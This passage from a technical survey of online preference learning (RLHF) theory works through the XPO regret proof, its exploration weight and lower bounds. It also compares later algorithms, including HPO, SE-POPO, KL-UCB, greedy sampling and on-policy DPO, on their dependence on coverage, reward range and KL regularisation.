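In round t, π_t minimises the XPO objective over the class. Since π⋆ is also in the class, π_t's total can't exceed π⋆'s:

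L(π_t) − L(π⋆) + γ · Σ_{i<t} [log π_t(ỹ_i | x_i) − log π⋆(ỹ_i | x_i)] ≤ 0.

The log-loss guarantee bounds the summed squared Hellinger error of π_t by L(π_t) − L(π⋆) + 2 log(|Π|/δ). Adding the two inequalities eliminates the log loss:

Σ_{i<t} E_i[D_H²(π_t, π⋆)] + γ · Σ_{i<t} [log π_t(ỹ_i | x_i) − log π⋆(ỹ_i | x_i)] ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ).

The first sum measures how badly π_t predicts labels on old pairs. The second uses t − 1 reference responses to estimate (t − 1)/β times the missed improvement A_t. Replacing this estimate with its expected value adds an error of order (γ/β) · V_max · √(t · log(|Π|T/δ)), because each log-ratio is bounded.

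The inverse-sigmoid inequality then turns label errors into reward errors. The summed Hellinger error is at least κ · S_t, where κ = 1/(8(V_max + R_max)e^(2R_max))². Writing ℓ for log(|Π|T/δ) and rescaling, the result for every round after the first is

A_t + (βκ/(γ(t − 1))) · S_t ≲ βℓ/(γ(t − 1)) + V_max · √(ℓ/(t − 1)).

Because S_t can't be negative, a policy can't make A_t large without exceeding this bound. So the learner can't keep overlooking a large improvement. The learner has no data in the first round, but the gap there is at most 6V_max.

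### Step 4: choosing the exploration weight

Taking η = βκ/(γT) in step 2 makes the charge for old errors small enough for step 3 to cover it in every round. The remaining terms add up over T rounds to

regret ≲ γ · T · C_cov · log T/(βκ) + (β/γ) · ℓ · log T + V_max · √(ℓT).

The first term, which grows with γ, is the cost of testing bad responses. The second, which falls as γ grows, is the cost of neglecting good ones. The two are equal when

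γ = β · √κ · √(ℓ/(T · C_cov)),

which is the theorem's choice. Both are then √(C_cov · T · ℓ/κ) · log T, and 1/√κ supplies the factor (V_max + R_max)e^(2R_max). One factor of log T comes from the potential argument and the other from adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds. Since γ is proportional to β, β cancels.

For the running example with T = 10,000, this gives γ ≈ 0.0002 if c = 1, about 50 times smaller than the 0.01 in the earlier illustration. After one unlucky loss, the exploration term alone would take about 1,000 rounds, instead of 19, to bring the rare response back. The reference policy produces that response about once every 100 rounds, so it would usually provide new evidence by chance before then. With this γ, the exploration term matters only for much rarer responses.

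### What the guarantee still requires

The formula for γ uses C_cov, which nobody knows how to compute for a language model, but a moderate error in γ has a limited effect. If γ is k times too large or too small, the two main terms together grow by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2. A factor of 10 error makes the bound about 5 times worse, so the same accuracy takes about 25 times as many comparisons. A developer with no estimate of C_cov could set it to 1 in the formula, and the number of comparisons would then grow like C_cov² instead of C_cov. The formula also needs T in advance, though a learner can start with a small T and restart with twice as many rounds whenever the rounds run out.

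Exact minimisation is a more serious requirement. The proof still works if π_t's total exceeds π⋆'s by Δ, with Δ added to the 2 log(|Π|/δ) in step 3. An optimiser that comes within log(|Π|/δ) of π⋆'s total worsens the bound only by a constant factor. With a million policies and δ = 0.01, this allowance is 18 units of loss over all comparisons so far, or 0.0018 per comparison after 10,000. But Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can minimise the XPO objective. This is open even for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, and even when there are few possible responses.

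The DPO identity in step 1 also needs deterministic transitions. The bound applies to the best iterate, or on average to an iterate picked at random. A developer would have to use validation data to find the best one.

### Compared with bounds that depend on the reference policy

Earlier guarantees for online preference learning depend on how well existing data or π_ref cover good responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also considers a variant that draws the second response from π_ref, but the guarantee for it requires an offline dataset that covers the best policy and is comparable in size to all the online data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the whole policy class, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage if the learned rewards are bounded.

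Both requirements are demanding when good responses are rare, as in the earlier example where π_ref writes the better of two responses one time in a million. The XPO theorem does not require π_ref to have good coverage, and *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses it as the online starting point for studying what a learner can gain from existing reward models.

Foster and colleagues prove that coverage by π_ref still matters for computation. They count how many responses an algorithm must sample from its models, whether or not anyone labels them. In the worst case this number is at least of order

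min(largest value of π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), e^(R_max/β)),

for any algorithm that reaches the model through sampling. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of labels from exponential to polynomial in 1/β, but it can't do the same for the number of generated texts. This can still be a good trade, since human labels or formal proof checks often cost more than generating another response.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It uses extra computation at generation time to search among responses from π_ref. Its running time is polynomial in the number of labels and in the largest ratio above. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods that explore only with policies from the class, as XPO does, can't match this in polynomial time. Changing the training loss therefore isn't enough to make exploration efficient in both labels and computation.

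A later paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), describes this theorem and the counterexample for online DPO as lower bounds for any learner, online or offline. This description is too broad if it refers to labels, because the counterexample covers only passive learners and the theorem counts generated responses. The later paper's own lower bound is for offline learning and shows that any method that sees only pairs from the base policy needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs that depends on that policy's coverage.

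### How tight the bound is

For rewards linear in d features, the more general version of the XPO theorem gives a gap of order R_max · e^(2R_max) · √(d²/T), up to logarithmic factors. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, prove that for every online algorithm there is a problem and a value of β for which the gap is at least of order √(d²/T). XPO's dependence on d and T is therefore optimal in this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

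Their lower bound doesn't involve C_cov, but the usual bandit argument gives one that does. It uses one prompt and K responses that are equally likely under π_ref. One response has reward ε, the others have reward 0, and β is much smaller than ε/log K. Each policy in the class is optimal for one choice of which response has reward ε, so C_cov is about K.

A comparison is informative only if it includes the special response, which then wins with probability σ(ε), or about 1/2 + ε/4. Detecting such a small advantage takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Since there are K candidates and each comparison tests two, any learner needs on the order of K/ε² comparisons to find the special response.

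With N equally likely prompts, each with its own special response, the requirement becomes N · K/ε². Coverability stays at about K, while log|Π| grows to N · log K. XPO's main term, C_cov · log|Π|/ε², is therefore within a factor of log K of this requirement. The bound is also loose in the logarithms of T and the factor (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max).

This tightness applies to the hardest problems with a given C_cov, and linear rewards can make a problem much easier. The lower bound also depends on choosing β after ε. For a fixed β and small enough ε, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that about 1/(βε) comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the reward range is bounded. This is compatible with the lower bound because β is below ε/log K in the hard example, so 1/(βε) is larger than log K/ε².

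### Adding offline comparisons

Many developers already have a preference dataset when online learning starts. Bose and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO) adds m offline pairs to XPO's log loss in each update and leaves the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged. In step 2 of the proof, these pairs add to the squared error in the denominator. If a policy is wrong about a new response, the offline data may already have revealed a related mistake, which leaves fewer errors to discover online.

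With linear rewards, the gain depends on d_hyb, the number of feature directions that the offline data cover poorly. When m is proportional to T, the gap is of order R_max · e^(2R_max) · √(d · d_hyb/T), up to logarithmic factors. If the offline data cover 90 of 100 directions well, HPO needs about a tenth as many online comparisons for the same bound. The gap can fall below the lower bound for purely online learning because the learner starts with more information.

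The offline data don't have to cover the best policy. Responses from mediocre policies also help if they vary in useful directions. Bose and colleagues tested this in simulation, not on a language model. The simulated problem had 500 responses and 100 features, and they started with 500 offline pairs drawn from π_ref. Offline methods did poorly on those pairs alone, but HPO had lower regret than the online methods. For the same total number of comparisons, HPO also had a smaller final gap than both the offline and online methods.

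### Other kinds of feedback

Chen and colleagues (2025) study learners that observe one numerical reward at the end of each episode. This reward is more informative than a comparison but doesn't show which step earned it. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes their algorithm needs is about C_cov · H³/ε² times the logarithm of the size of its function classes. The result holds with random transitions and uses coverability over state-action pairs, which can be far smaller than the trajectory version. Their preference algorithm has the same rate, with a constant that depends on how noisy the labels are.

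To achieve these gains, the method needs a class of reward functions as well as a class of value functions, and it assumes Bellman completeness. It must also fit rewards and values together, because Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can trap the learner in uninformative behaviour forever. In each round, the learner runs one episode for every step h, following the current policy up to h and π_ref afterwards.

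For language models, the two kinds of coverability are the same and the transitions are deterministic, so this method has little advantage over XPO. The method's bound includes a factor of H³, which is 125 million for a 500-token response, while XPO's bound has no explicit dependence on length. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions and numerical rewards, which needs only realizability and one episode per round.

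They also show that coverability is unusually robust to weaker feedback. They construct two-step problems whose rewards are a simple nonlinear function of d features. A learner that observes the reward at each step can solve these problems in about d²/ε² episodes, but any algorithm that observes only the total reward needs a number of episodes exponential in d. Guarantees based on the structure of the reward can therefore fail when feedback arrives only at the end, whereas those based on coverability worsen by at most about a factor of H.

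General preferences require a different proof because the quantity u_π in step 1 is undefined without a reward function. Xie and colleagues leave this case to future work. Wu and colleagues treat it by directly bounding the difference between the learned policy and an ideal one. Their method samples greedily from the current estimate, without optimism or pessimism. In the offline setting, they prove that about 1/ε comparisons suffice if the data have good coverage, which they believe is the first such result for general preferences.

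## The exponential dependence on the reward range

The XPO bound on the number of comparisons contains a factor of e^(4R_max). If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, R_max is log 99, or about 4.6, and the factor is 99⁴, or about 96 million. The factor is 6,561 at 90% and about a trillion at 99.9%. Assuming 99% is conservative because R_max covers every possible response, including gibberish that the model hardly ever writes.

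Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on R_max "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and noted that every earlier guarantee had it, offline and online. But *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose bound is polynomial in R_max. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are uninformative when the two responses in a pair have very different rewards, but the learner has some control over how large that difference is.

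### What a lopsided comparison reveals

Suppose a prompt has one poor response with reward 0 and two good responses with rewards 8 and 10. Against the poor response, the response with reward 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the one with reward 8 loses about once in 3,000. If a learner always compares the good responses with the poor one, both win almost every time, and the learner needs thousands of labels to tell them apart. If it compares the good responses with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about ten labels are usually enough to identify it.

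For large reward differences, the information in a label shrinks exponentially with the difference. This justifies a factor of about e^(R_max), or 99 when R_max = log 99, in the number of comparisons.

The rest of the 96 million comes from the proof. The tighter version of the sigmoid inversion inequality reduces e^(4R_max) to e^(2R_max). Keeping the squared Hellinger distance, instead of replacing it with the squared difference in probability, reduces it again to e^(R_max). With a suitably larger exploration weight, XPO therefore needs only about

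(V_max + R_max)² · e^(R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms.

XPO can't avoid that last exponential. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using an example like the one above but with rewards of R_max and R_max − 2 for the good responses. The reference policy produces each good response with probability 1/M and otherwise produces the poor one. As long as neither good response loses to the poor one, the learner's best fit gives both the maximum reward, so its policy produces them equally often. At β = 0.1, this policy's J_β is about 0.93 below the optimum. With constant probability, and for any exploration weight, the learner stays a constant below the optimum for min(M, e^(R_max)/2) rounds. That can be about 11,000 rounds when R_max = 10, but only about 50 when R_max = log 99.

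Drawing both responses from the current policy can be worse. Li and Yan consider VPO with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0, and a calibration policy that favours the good one. If the learner doesn't sample the good response early, VPO's bonus favours reward functions that assign much higher rewards to the other two. The learner then keeps comparing the two bad responses. With probability at least 0.16, this lasts for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds, or about 11,000 when R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

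### Measuring regret in win probability

SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization) repeatedly runs a simpler algorithm, POPO. During one run of POPO, a fixed policy π_sam, called the sampler, writes the second response in every round. POPO aims for low preference regret, which measures shortfalls in win probability against the sampler instead of shortfalls in reward:

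Reg_pref(T) = Σ_t E[P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y_t beats y′)].

Here y⋆ comes from the policy with the highest expected reward, y_t from π_t and y′ from π_sam. After each round, POPO minimises

L(π) − γ · E[σ(f_π(x, y, y′))],

where L is the DPO loss, y comes from π and y′ from π_sam. The expectation is the win rate that π would have against the sampler if its implicit rewards were correct. In the running example, with π_ref as the sampler, this is 50% for π_ref and 73% for π⋆. POPO is therefore optimistic about win rates, whereas XPO is optimistic about rewards.

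With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant, Chen and colleagues prove that

Reg_pref(T) ≲ √(d · T · log(T/d) · log(|Π|/δ)) + β · T · C_KL,

where d is the number of features that determine the win probabilities and C_KL is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from π_ref. R_max doesn't appear. As in XPO's proof, optimism limits the improvement that the learner can overlook, and old comparisons limit its prediction errors. But both quantities are now win probabilities, which the log-loss guarantee controls directly, so the proof never inverts the sigmoid.

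(The theorem as printed sets γ to order 1/√T. The proof needs the reciprocal, of order √T, because this exploration term is a single average, while the log loss is a sum over all comparisons.)

Computing the exploration term exactly requires sampling new responses from π throughout the optimisation. Chen and colleagues show that the learner can instead use E[σ(−β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)))], which can be computed from the sampler's responses alone. The error is at most β/2 times the divergence from π_ref of the policy that π's implicit reward would favour without a penalty. This version is close to XPO's term but adds a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

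### Replacing the opponent

Low preference regret against a weak sampler doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, responses with rewards 8 and 10 have win rates only 0.03 percentage points apart against a response with reward 0. SE-POPO therefore updates the sampler between POPO runs. The first run uses π_ref as the sampler, and each later run uses the previous run's output, a uniform mixture of that run's policies.

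The table shows how this works when the best response's reward is 10 higher than the initial opponent's and each run finds a response whose win rate is 5 percentage points below the best response's.

| Run | Best response's win rate against the opponent | New response's win rate | New response's reward above the opponent's | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 94.995% | 2.9 | 7.1 |
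| 2 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 81.4% | 76.4% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A response that wins 95% of the time must have a much higher reward than its opponent, so even with a rough estimate of win rates, the learner can find a better opponent for the next run. By the fourth run, the comparisons are close enough that a 5-point error in win rate corresponds to a small error in reward. To do as well in one run against the original opponent, the learner would need a win-rate error below 0.002 percentage points.

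### Where the seventh power comes from

SE-POPO makes about R_max runs of T rounds each. If β shrinks faster than 1/√T and C_KL is bounded, the expected reward of the returned policy falls short of the best by at most order

R_max³ · √(d · log(T/d) · log(|Π|/δ) / T).

Reducing the shortfall to ε takes about d · R_max⁷ · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons across all runs, up to logarithmic factors. To track the powers of R_max, we write a for the average preference regret in a run, which is of order √(d · log(T/d) · log(|Π|/δ)/T).

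1. Suppose a new response is at most 1 better than its opponent in reward. Then its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. Such a response wins at most 73% of the time. If the best response wins more than 80%, their win rates differ by at least 5 points, while their rewards differ by at most R_max. The same holds if the new response wins less than 45%, since the best one wins at least half the time. In the remaining cases both comparisons are close, and the sigmoid is steep enough for a direct conversion.
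2. Each run should bring the opponent's maximum shortfall down by 1. When a response misses this target, it has gained less than 1 on its opponent, so step 1 applies and the miss contributes to preference regret. Misses therefore have probability at most of order R_max · a per run, or R_max² · a over all the runs.
3. In the last run, the opponent is within 1 of the best response except with that probability. Step 1 then bounds the shortfall in reward by about R_max · a, and the exceptions cost at most R_max each. The total is of order R_max³ · a.
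4. Bringing this below ε takes a number of rounds per run proportional to R_max⁶/ε². Multiplying by the number of runs gives R_max⁷.

The next table compares how the bounds depend on R_max, taking V_max = R_max and leaving out constants and logarithms. The XPO bound with e^(R_max) comes from the sharper analysis.

| How often the best response beats the worst | R_max | XPO, as published | XPO, sharper analysis | SE-POPO |
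|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 130,000 | 170 | 250 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 8.1 billion | 8,400 | 43,000 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 190,000 | 750,000 |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 5 × 10^22 | 53 million | 27 million |

SE-POPO's bound is much better than the published XPO bound across the whole range of R_max, but it is better than the sharper XPO bound only when R_max is above about 10. The SE-POPO proof may also be loose, since nothing suggests that the seventh power of R_max is necessary.

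### The price of removing the exponential

The theorem assumes that the win probability of every pair is linear in d known features. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward generally doesn't satisfy this assumption, because passing the reward through a sigmoid makes the win probability nonlinear. Chen and colleagues also prove a version with a more general measure, the preference-based generalised eluder coefficient. It is the smallest d for which the total error in win probability on new pairs is at most √(d · S) + √(dT), where S is the sum over all rounds of the squared errors on earlier pairs.

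The SE-POPO analysis doesn't bound this coefficient by coverability, but the potential argument behind XPO does. The sampler stays fixed during a run, so its probabilities cancel as π_ref's do in XPO, and the coefficient is at most of order C_cov · log T. SE-POPO therefore needs about C_cov · R_max⁷ · log|Π|/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here C_cov is the coverability of the policy class for a very small β, and it may be larger than at a moderate β.

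SE-POPO removes the exponential from its guarantee for plain expected reward, but not for J_β at a fixed β. With β fixed, its bound contains a term β · R_max³ · C_KL that does not shrink with more comparisons. Suppose R_max is 4.6 and π_ref writes the best response one time in a million, so C_KL is 13.8. Ignoring constants, β must then be below 0.00007 to bring this term under 0.1. Li and Yan report that the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, were around 0.01 to 0.02. The XPO theorem, by contrast, holds for J_β at any β.

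The result also concerns only the returned policy. In the example with four runs, every response in the first run may have a reward more than 7 below the best. Reward regret can therefore grow linearly in T during the early runs, even though preference regret stays of order √T. Each run starts from π_ref and doesn't reuse earlier labels.

### Later algorithms

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts preference regret and POPO's exploration term, and puts its own data-dependent bonus inside the sigmoid. For rewards linear in d features, its regret bound contains a term of order e^(O(S)) · d√T, where S now limits the size of the reward weights and therefore the reward differences. The exponential returns even with preference regret because the bonus must exceed the possible error in a reward difference, which the proof calculates using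 the sigmoid's slope at the largest allowed difference.

Li and Yan work with J_β at a fixed β, for a single prompt with A possible responses. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so both responses improve as the learner does. Its exploration term uses the latest policy as the baseline instead of π_ref. For β = 0, the regret in plain reward is of order (A^(3/2) · R_max^(3/2) + A² · R_max) · √T, up to logarithmic factors. In this simple setting, they therefore bound the reward regret that SE-POPO does not bound.

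For β > 0, the main term of their bound is

M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in A, R_max and log T. M now limits how many times likelier π_ref is to write a clearly worse response than a better one. The exponent of T is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids the exponential must accept a slower rate in T. They leave open whether their own rate is optimal and whether the result extends to many prompts.

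Li and Yan describe their bound as polynomial in all model parameters, but M^β can be exponential in R_max. If π_ref produces the best response with probability about 1/M, the KL penalty for switching to that response is roughly β log M, so M^β is roughly e raised to the penalty. The penalty is 1/8 in Xie and colleagues' two-response counterexample, so M^β is only 1.13 there. But switching can be worthwhile for any penalty up to nearly R_max, and as the penalty nears R_max, M^β approaches e^(R_max). For the regularised objective, Li and Yan's bound therefore avoids exponential dependence on R_max only when the penalty for reaching good responses is small.

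## Logarithmic regret, and learning without an exploration term

Every regret bound described so far grows at least as fast as √T. If β stays fixed, regret can grow as slowly as log T, because the KL penalty makes small mistakes add much less regret. Some learners achieve this without an exploration term. This is consistent with the exponential failure of online DPO once the constants in front of log T are taken into account.

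### Why a small error costs its square

Take one prompt with two responses. Their true difference in reward is Δ, but the learner's fit gives Δ + e. By the formula for π⋆, the log-odds of the first response are its log-odds under π_ref plus the reward difference divided by β, so the error shifts them by e/β. The gap in J_β is β times the divergence of π from π⋆. Because π⋆ maximises J_β, the gap has no term proportional to e, and a second-order expansion gives

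gap = p(1 − p) · e²/(2β) ≤ e²/(8β),

where p is the probability of the first response under some policy between π and π⋆.

Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability, one is better by d, and the learner estimates that the other is better by d. The gap is then exactly d · tanh(d/(2β)). At β = 0.1, the gap is 1.00 for d = 1, 0.046 for d = 0.1, and 0.0005 for d = 0.01. Without the penalty, the learner would always pick the wrong response, and the gap would be d. The penalty helps only when the error is small compared with β.

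*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves that, for any number of responses, the gap is at most 1/β times the variance of the reward error under a policy between π and π⋆. Most of the difficulty in the rest of the analysis comes from this intermediate policy, because the learner's data aren't sampled from it.

### From √T to log T

If a learner has tried each of K responses about t/K times, its squared error on each is about K/t. Without the penalty, the regret in round t is about √(K/t), which adds up to order √(KT) over T rounds. The regret per round is about K/(βt) with the penalty, so the total is about (K/β) · log T.

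Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound of this kind for online learning that doesn't assume good coverage. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits rewards by least squares and gives each response a bonus that is larger where the data are thin. It then uses the policy that would be optimal for the inflated rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order

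(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of reward functions in the class and d is its eluder dimension.

The bonus also solves the problem of the intermediate policy. If the inflated reward is never below the true one, the error bound is largest at the learner's end of the path from π⋆ to π. The learner can therefore measure its squared error under π_t, the policy collecting its data. Earlier proofs used the optimality of π_t only to discard a negative term, which left a sum of unsquared errors and a √T rate.

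KL-UCB learns from numerical rewards. Zhao and colleagues say that the result extends readily to comparisons, but the flat ends of the sigmoid would add a factor that depends on R_max. In *Sharp Analysis*, this factor is e^(R_max).

For a single prompt with K responses and numerical rewards, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, come close to settling the question:

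- If β is at least √(K/T), a version of KL-UCB has regret of order (K/β) · log²T, and no algorithm can beat (K/β) · log(β²T/K) on every problem.
- If β is smaller, the regret is of order √(KT), as it would be without a penalty.

Both statements leave out some logarithmic factors. Confusing two rewards that differ by Δ adds regret on the order of Δ²/β in the first regime and Δ in the second. Ji and colleagues also ran the algorithm for a million rounds on problems with four responses. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret kept growing like √T. With β between 0.002 and 0.2, its growth slowed over time, more so for larger β.

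Ignoring logarithmic factors, the fast bound becomes the smaller one after about K/β² rounds. For 100 responses, this is 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 0.01. If the bounds keep their powers of log T and all constants are 1, the crossover at β = 0.1 comes only after about 57 million rounds.

### Greedy learning

Wu and colleagues drop the bonus. In each round, their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π_ref, fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and moves to the policy that is optimal for that reward. They call this greedy because the learner takes its estimate at face value, though its responses are still random. Apart from fitting a reward instead of a policy, this is XPO with γ = 0. For Bradley-Terry labels and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove regret of order

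e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

The proof handles the in-between policy using the earlier bound on log-ratios, which keeps every candidate policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref on every response. Data from π_ref therefore cover all these policies, up to a factor of some power of e^(1/β). The exploration comes from the second response, which is drawn from π_ref in every round.

In the two-response example, suppose π_ref writes the rarer response with probability p. Under any current policy, at least a fraction p of the comparisons contain both responses. After t rounds the squared error is therefore at most about 1/(pt), and the regret is about log T/(βp). In the counterexample for online DPO, p is exp(−1/(8β)), so the regret is logarithmic in T with a constant exponential in 1/β. Xie and colleagues proved that the learner can waste ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is consistent with the theorem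 of Wu and colleagues, because log T describes how regret grows after those rounds.

A better proof could not remove the exponential. Suppose the rare response is better by 1 and has probability e^(−0.9/β) under π_ref. Switching to it then improves J_β by about 0.1, but by the same argument as in the counterexample, a greedy learner can miss it for about ½ e^(0.9/β) rounds, which is 4,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 33 million at β = 0.05.

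Later papers quote larger constant factors for the greedy bound. Ji and colleagues give (1/β) · e^(2/β). Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give e^(9/β) when discussing general preferences. At β = 0.1, the original factor is 22,000, Ji and colleagues' is 4.9 billion, and Lee, Hong and colleagues' is 10^39. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1, with six responses and five-dimensional features. The regret of greedy sampling was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods and grew at a similar rate. However, at β = 1 no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under π_ref.

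Lee and colleagues remove the exponential by assuming better data. Their preferences may be circular, with win probabilities that depend on a matrix product of the two responses' features. In each round, one response comes from the greedy policy and the other from an exploration policy that varies in every feature direction. The smallest variation in any direction is C_min. Their regret measures how far the greedy policy falls short of an even score against its strongest opponent, after penalties. It is at most of order

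min( d⁴ · log²T/(β · C_min), d² · √T · log T/√C_min ),

leaving out the slope of the sigmoid. Here d is the number of features. The bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, so fast rates don't depend on special properties of the KL divergence. It also remains meaningful as β goes to zero, since the second term takes over.

The exploration policy replaces the optimism used in KL-UCB. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several models or at several temperatures gives enough variety in practice. That is plausible for variation in style, but changing the temperature won't reliably produce a kind of answer that none of the models tends to write. The bound is also large. With ten features and C_min = 0.1, the best possible value, it falls below T only after about 21 million rounds, even with the constants set to 1.

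### Counting only the top response

Kang argues that greedy learning looks slower than it is because KL-regularised regret also counts errors in the rest of the distribution. Let y⋆(x) be the response with the highest true reward among those π_ref can write, and ŷ_t(x) the one with the highest fitted reward after t rounds. Temperature-zero regret is

Σ_t E[r(x, y⋆(x)) − r(x, ŷ_t(x))].

Temperature-zero regret leaves out the KL penalty and the probabilities the policy assigns to responses, so a policy at β = 1 that writes the best response 2.7% of the time can have zero regret. It also excludes the responses that labellers read during training, because the learner samples those from its randomised policy. For a language model, nobody can search all possible texts for ŷ_t(x), so a deployed system would have to use the best response from a sample.

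Kang proves that, under this measure, the total regret of a greedy learner stays below a constant however long it runs. The corresponding offline error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In the proof, a reward function that ranks the wrong response first has an expected log loss that exceeds that of the true reward by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a function still fits the data best after t rounds then falls like e^(−ct), and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

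The fixed amount exists because the theorem requires a compact class of reward functions in which, for every function, the top response beats all others by at least some margin at almost every prompt. Kang presents the margin as realistic because people can't reliably notice tiny differences, but requiring it of every candidate reward function is restrictive. Two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must agree on the top response. If any function in the class can be changed continuously into any other, as with networks whose weights range over a ball, then all the functions agree on the top response and there is nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore nontrivial only for classes that fall into separate clusters, such as finite ones. Kang acknowledges that the class in his experiments violates the margin condition, because it contains a reward function that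 gives every response the same reward.

The constant can also be very large. For pairwise comparisons it contains e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring, and it grows when π_ref rarely produces informative pairs. In the running example, the rewards are 1 and 0, β = 0.1, and π_ref writes the good response 1% of the time. With only the true reward and its reverse in the class, the constant is about 6 × 10^41. Even with β = 1 and π_ref writing both responses equally often, it is about 900,000.

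Part of this comes from loose analysis, but the actual regret can also be high. Kang's learner draws both responses from its current policy. In the running example, one unlucky label (a 27% chance) moves it to the pessimistic policy from the XPO illustration, and it then takes about a million rounds before it again draws a pair containing both responses. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 290,000. The offline bound contains no β, because π_ref generates every response, and it guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 40 million comparisons.

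In Kang's simulations, the online learner made almost no errors after about 100 rounds. The simulations used six responses, a margin of 0.27 and values of β from 1/3 to 1, where the learner is unlikely to get stuck.

### How each batch improves the next

A learner that starts with a decent policy collects better data, which gives it a still better policy. The simplest version has two stages. In *Sharp Analysis*, the learner first labels responses from π_ref until its reward error is below β on every response. The policy that is optimal for this estimate then gives every response at least e^(−4) times the probability that the in-between policy gives it. Data from this policy suffice for the rest. The two stages need about

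D² · e^(R_max) · log N/β² and e^(R_max) · log N/(βε)

comparisons, where D² measures how much larger the squared error on one response can be than the average over π_ref's responses.

With two responses, D² is about 1/(4p). In the running example, ignoring the factors e^(R_max) and log N, the first stage takes about 2,500 comparisons, and the second takes 1,000 to reach a gap of 0.01. Coverage by π_ref affects only the first stage, so a smaller target gap doesn't increase the number of comparisons that poor coverage adds. But in the counterexample with β = 0.01, where π_ref writes the rare response once in 268,000 samples, the first stage alone takes about 670 million comparisons.

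*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* repeats the step many times. In each round, the learner draws n pairs from its current policy, refits by DPO on that batch alone, and keeps the penalty tied to π_ref. Each policy is π_ref reweighted by exp(θ·φ), where φ lists d known features and the weights θ have length at most R. Let r_k be the distance of the k-th policy's weights from those of π⋆, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of π⋆ by any policy within distance r, measured by how much the features vary under each policy. With high probability,

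r_{k+1}² ≲ e^(4βR) · d · C(r_k)/(λβ²n),

up to a logarithm, where λ is the smallest variation of the features under π⋆. If the batch is large enough to reduce the distance, C falls as well, and the next batch of the same size reduces the distance further.

The paper notes that C(r) is at most e^(2r). Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), R = 5, and the batch size is just large enough for the first batch to reduce the distance from 5 to 1. The second batch then reduces it to 0.018 and the third to 0.007, close to the lowest value that n allows. If all three batches were sampled from π_ref, the distance would be 0.58.

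The theorem shows that if βR stays near 1, meaning the rewards are bounded, and n is at least of order C(R) times the other constants, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per batch until it reaches the floor. Reaching an error of ε takes about R²/ε² + C(R) · log(R/ε) comparisons, counting only the dependence on R and ε. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from π_ref needs C(R)/ε² comparisons. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, λ > 0, a policy class that contains π⋆, and a mild condition on how C grows.

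The minimum batch size here has the same exponential problem as online DPO. With two responses, C(R)/λ is at least about 1/p, so the first batch must be large enough to contain the rare response many times. In the counterexample with β = 0.01, the theorem's constants make the minimum batch size more than 100 million pairs, and the theorem gives no guarantee for smaller batches.

The recursion also implies that if C grows faster than quadratically, the learner can use a large first batch, smaller ones in the middle and a large last one, with the number of batches independent of the final accuracy. The paper also proposes avoiding the dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen so that the features vary in every direction. Two batches of about dR²/ε² pairs then suffice. But this reintroduces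 deliberate exploration, and finding the distribution requires a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt.

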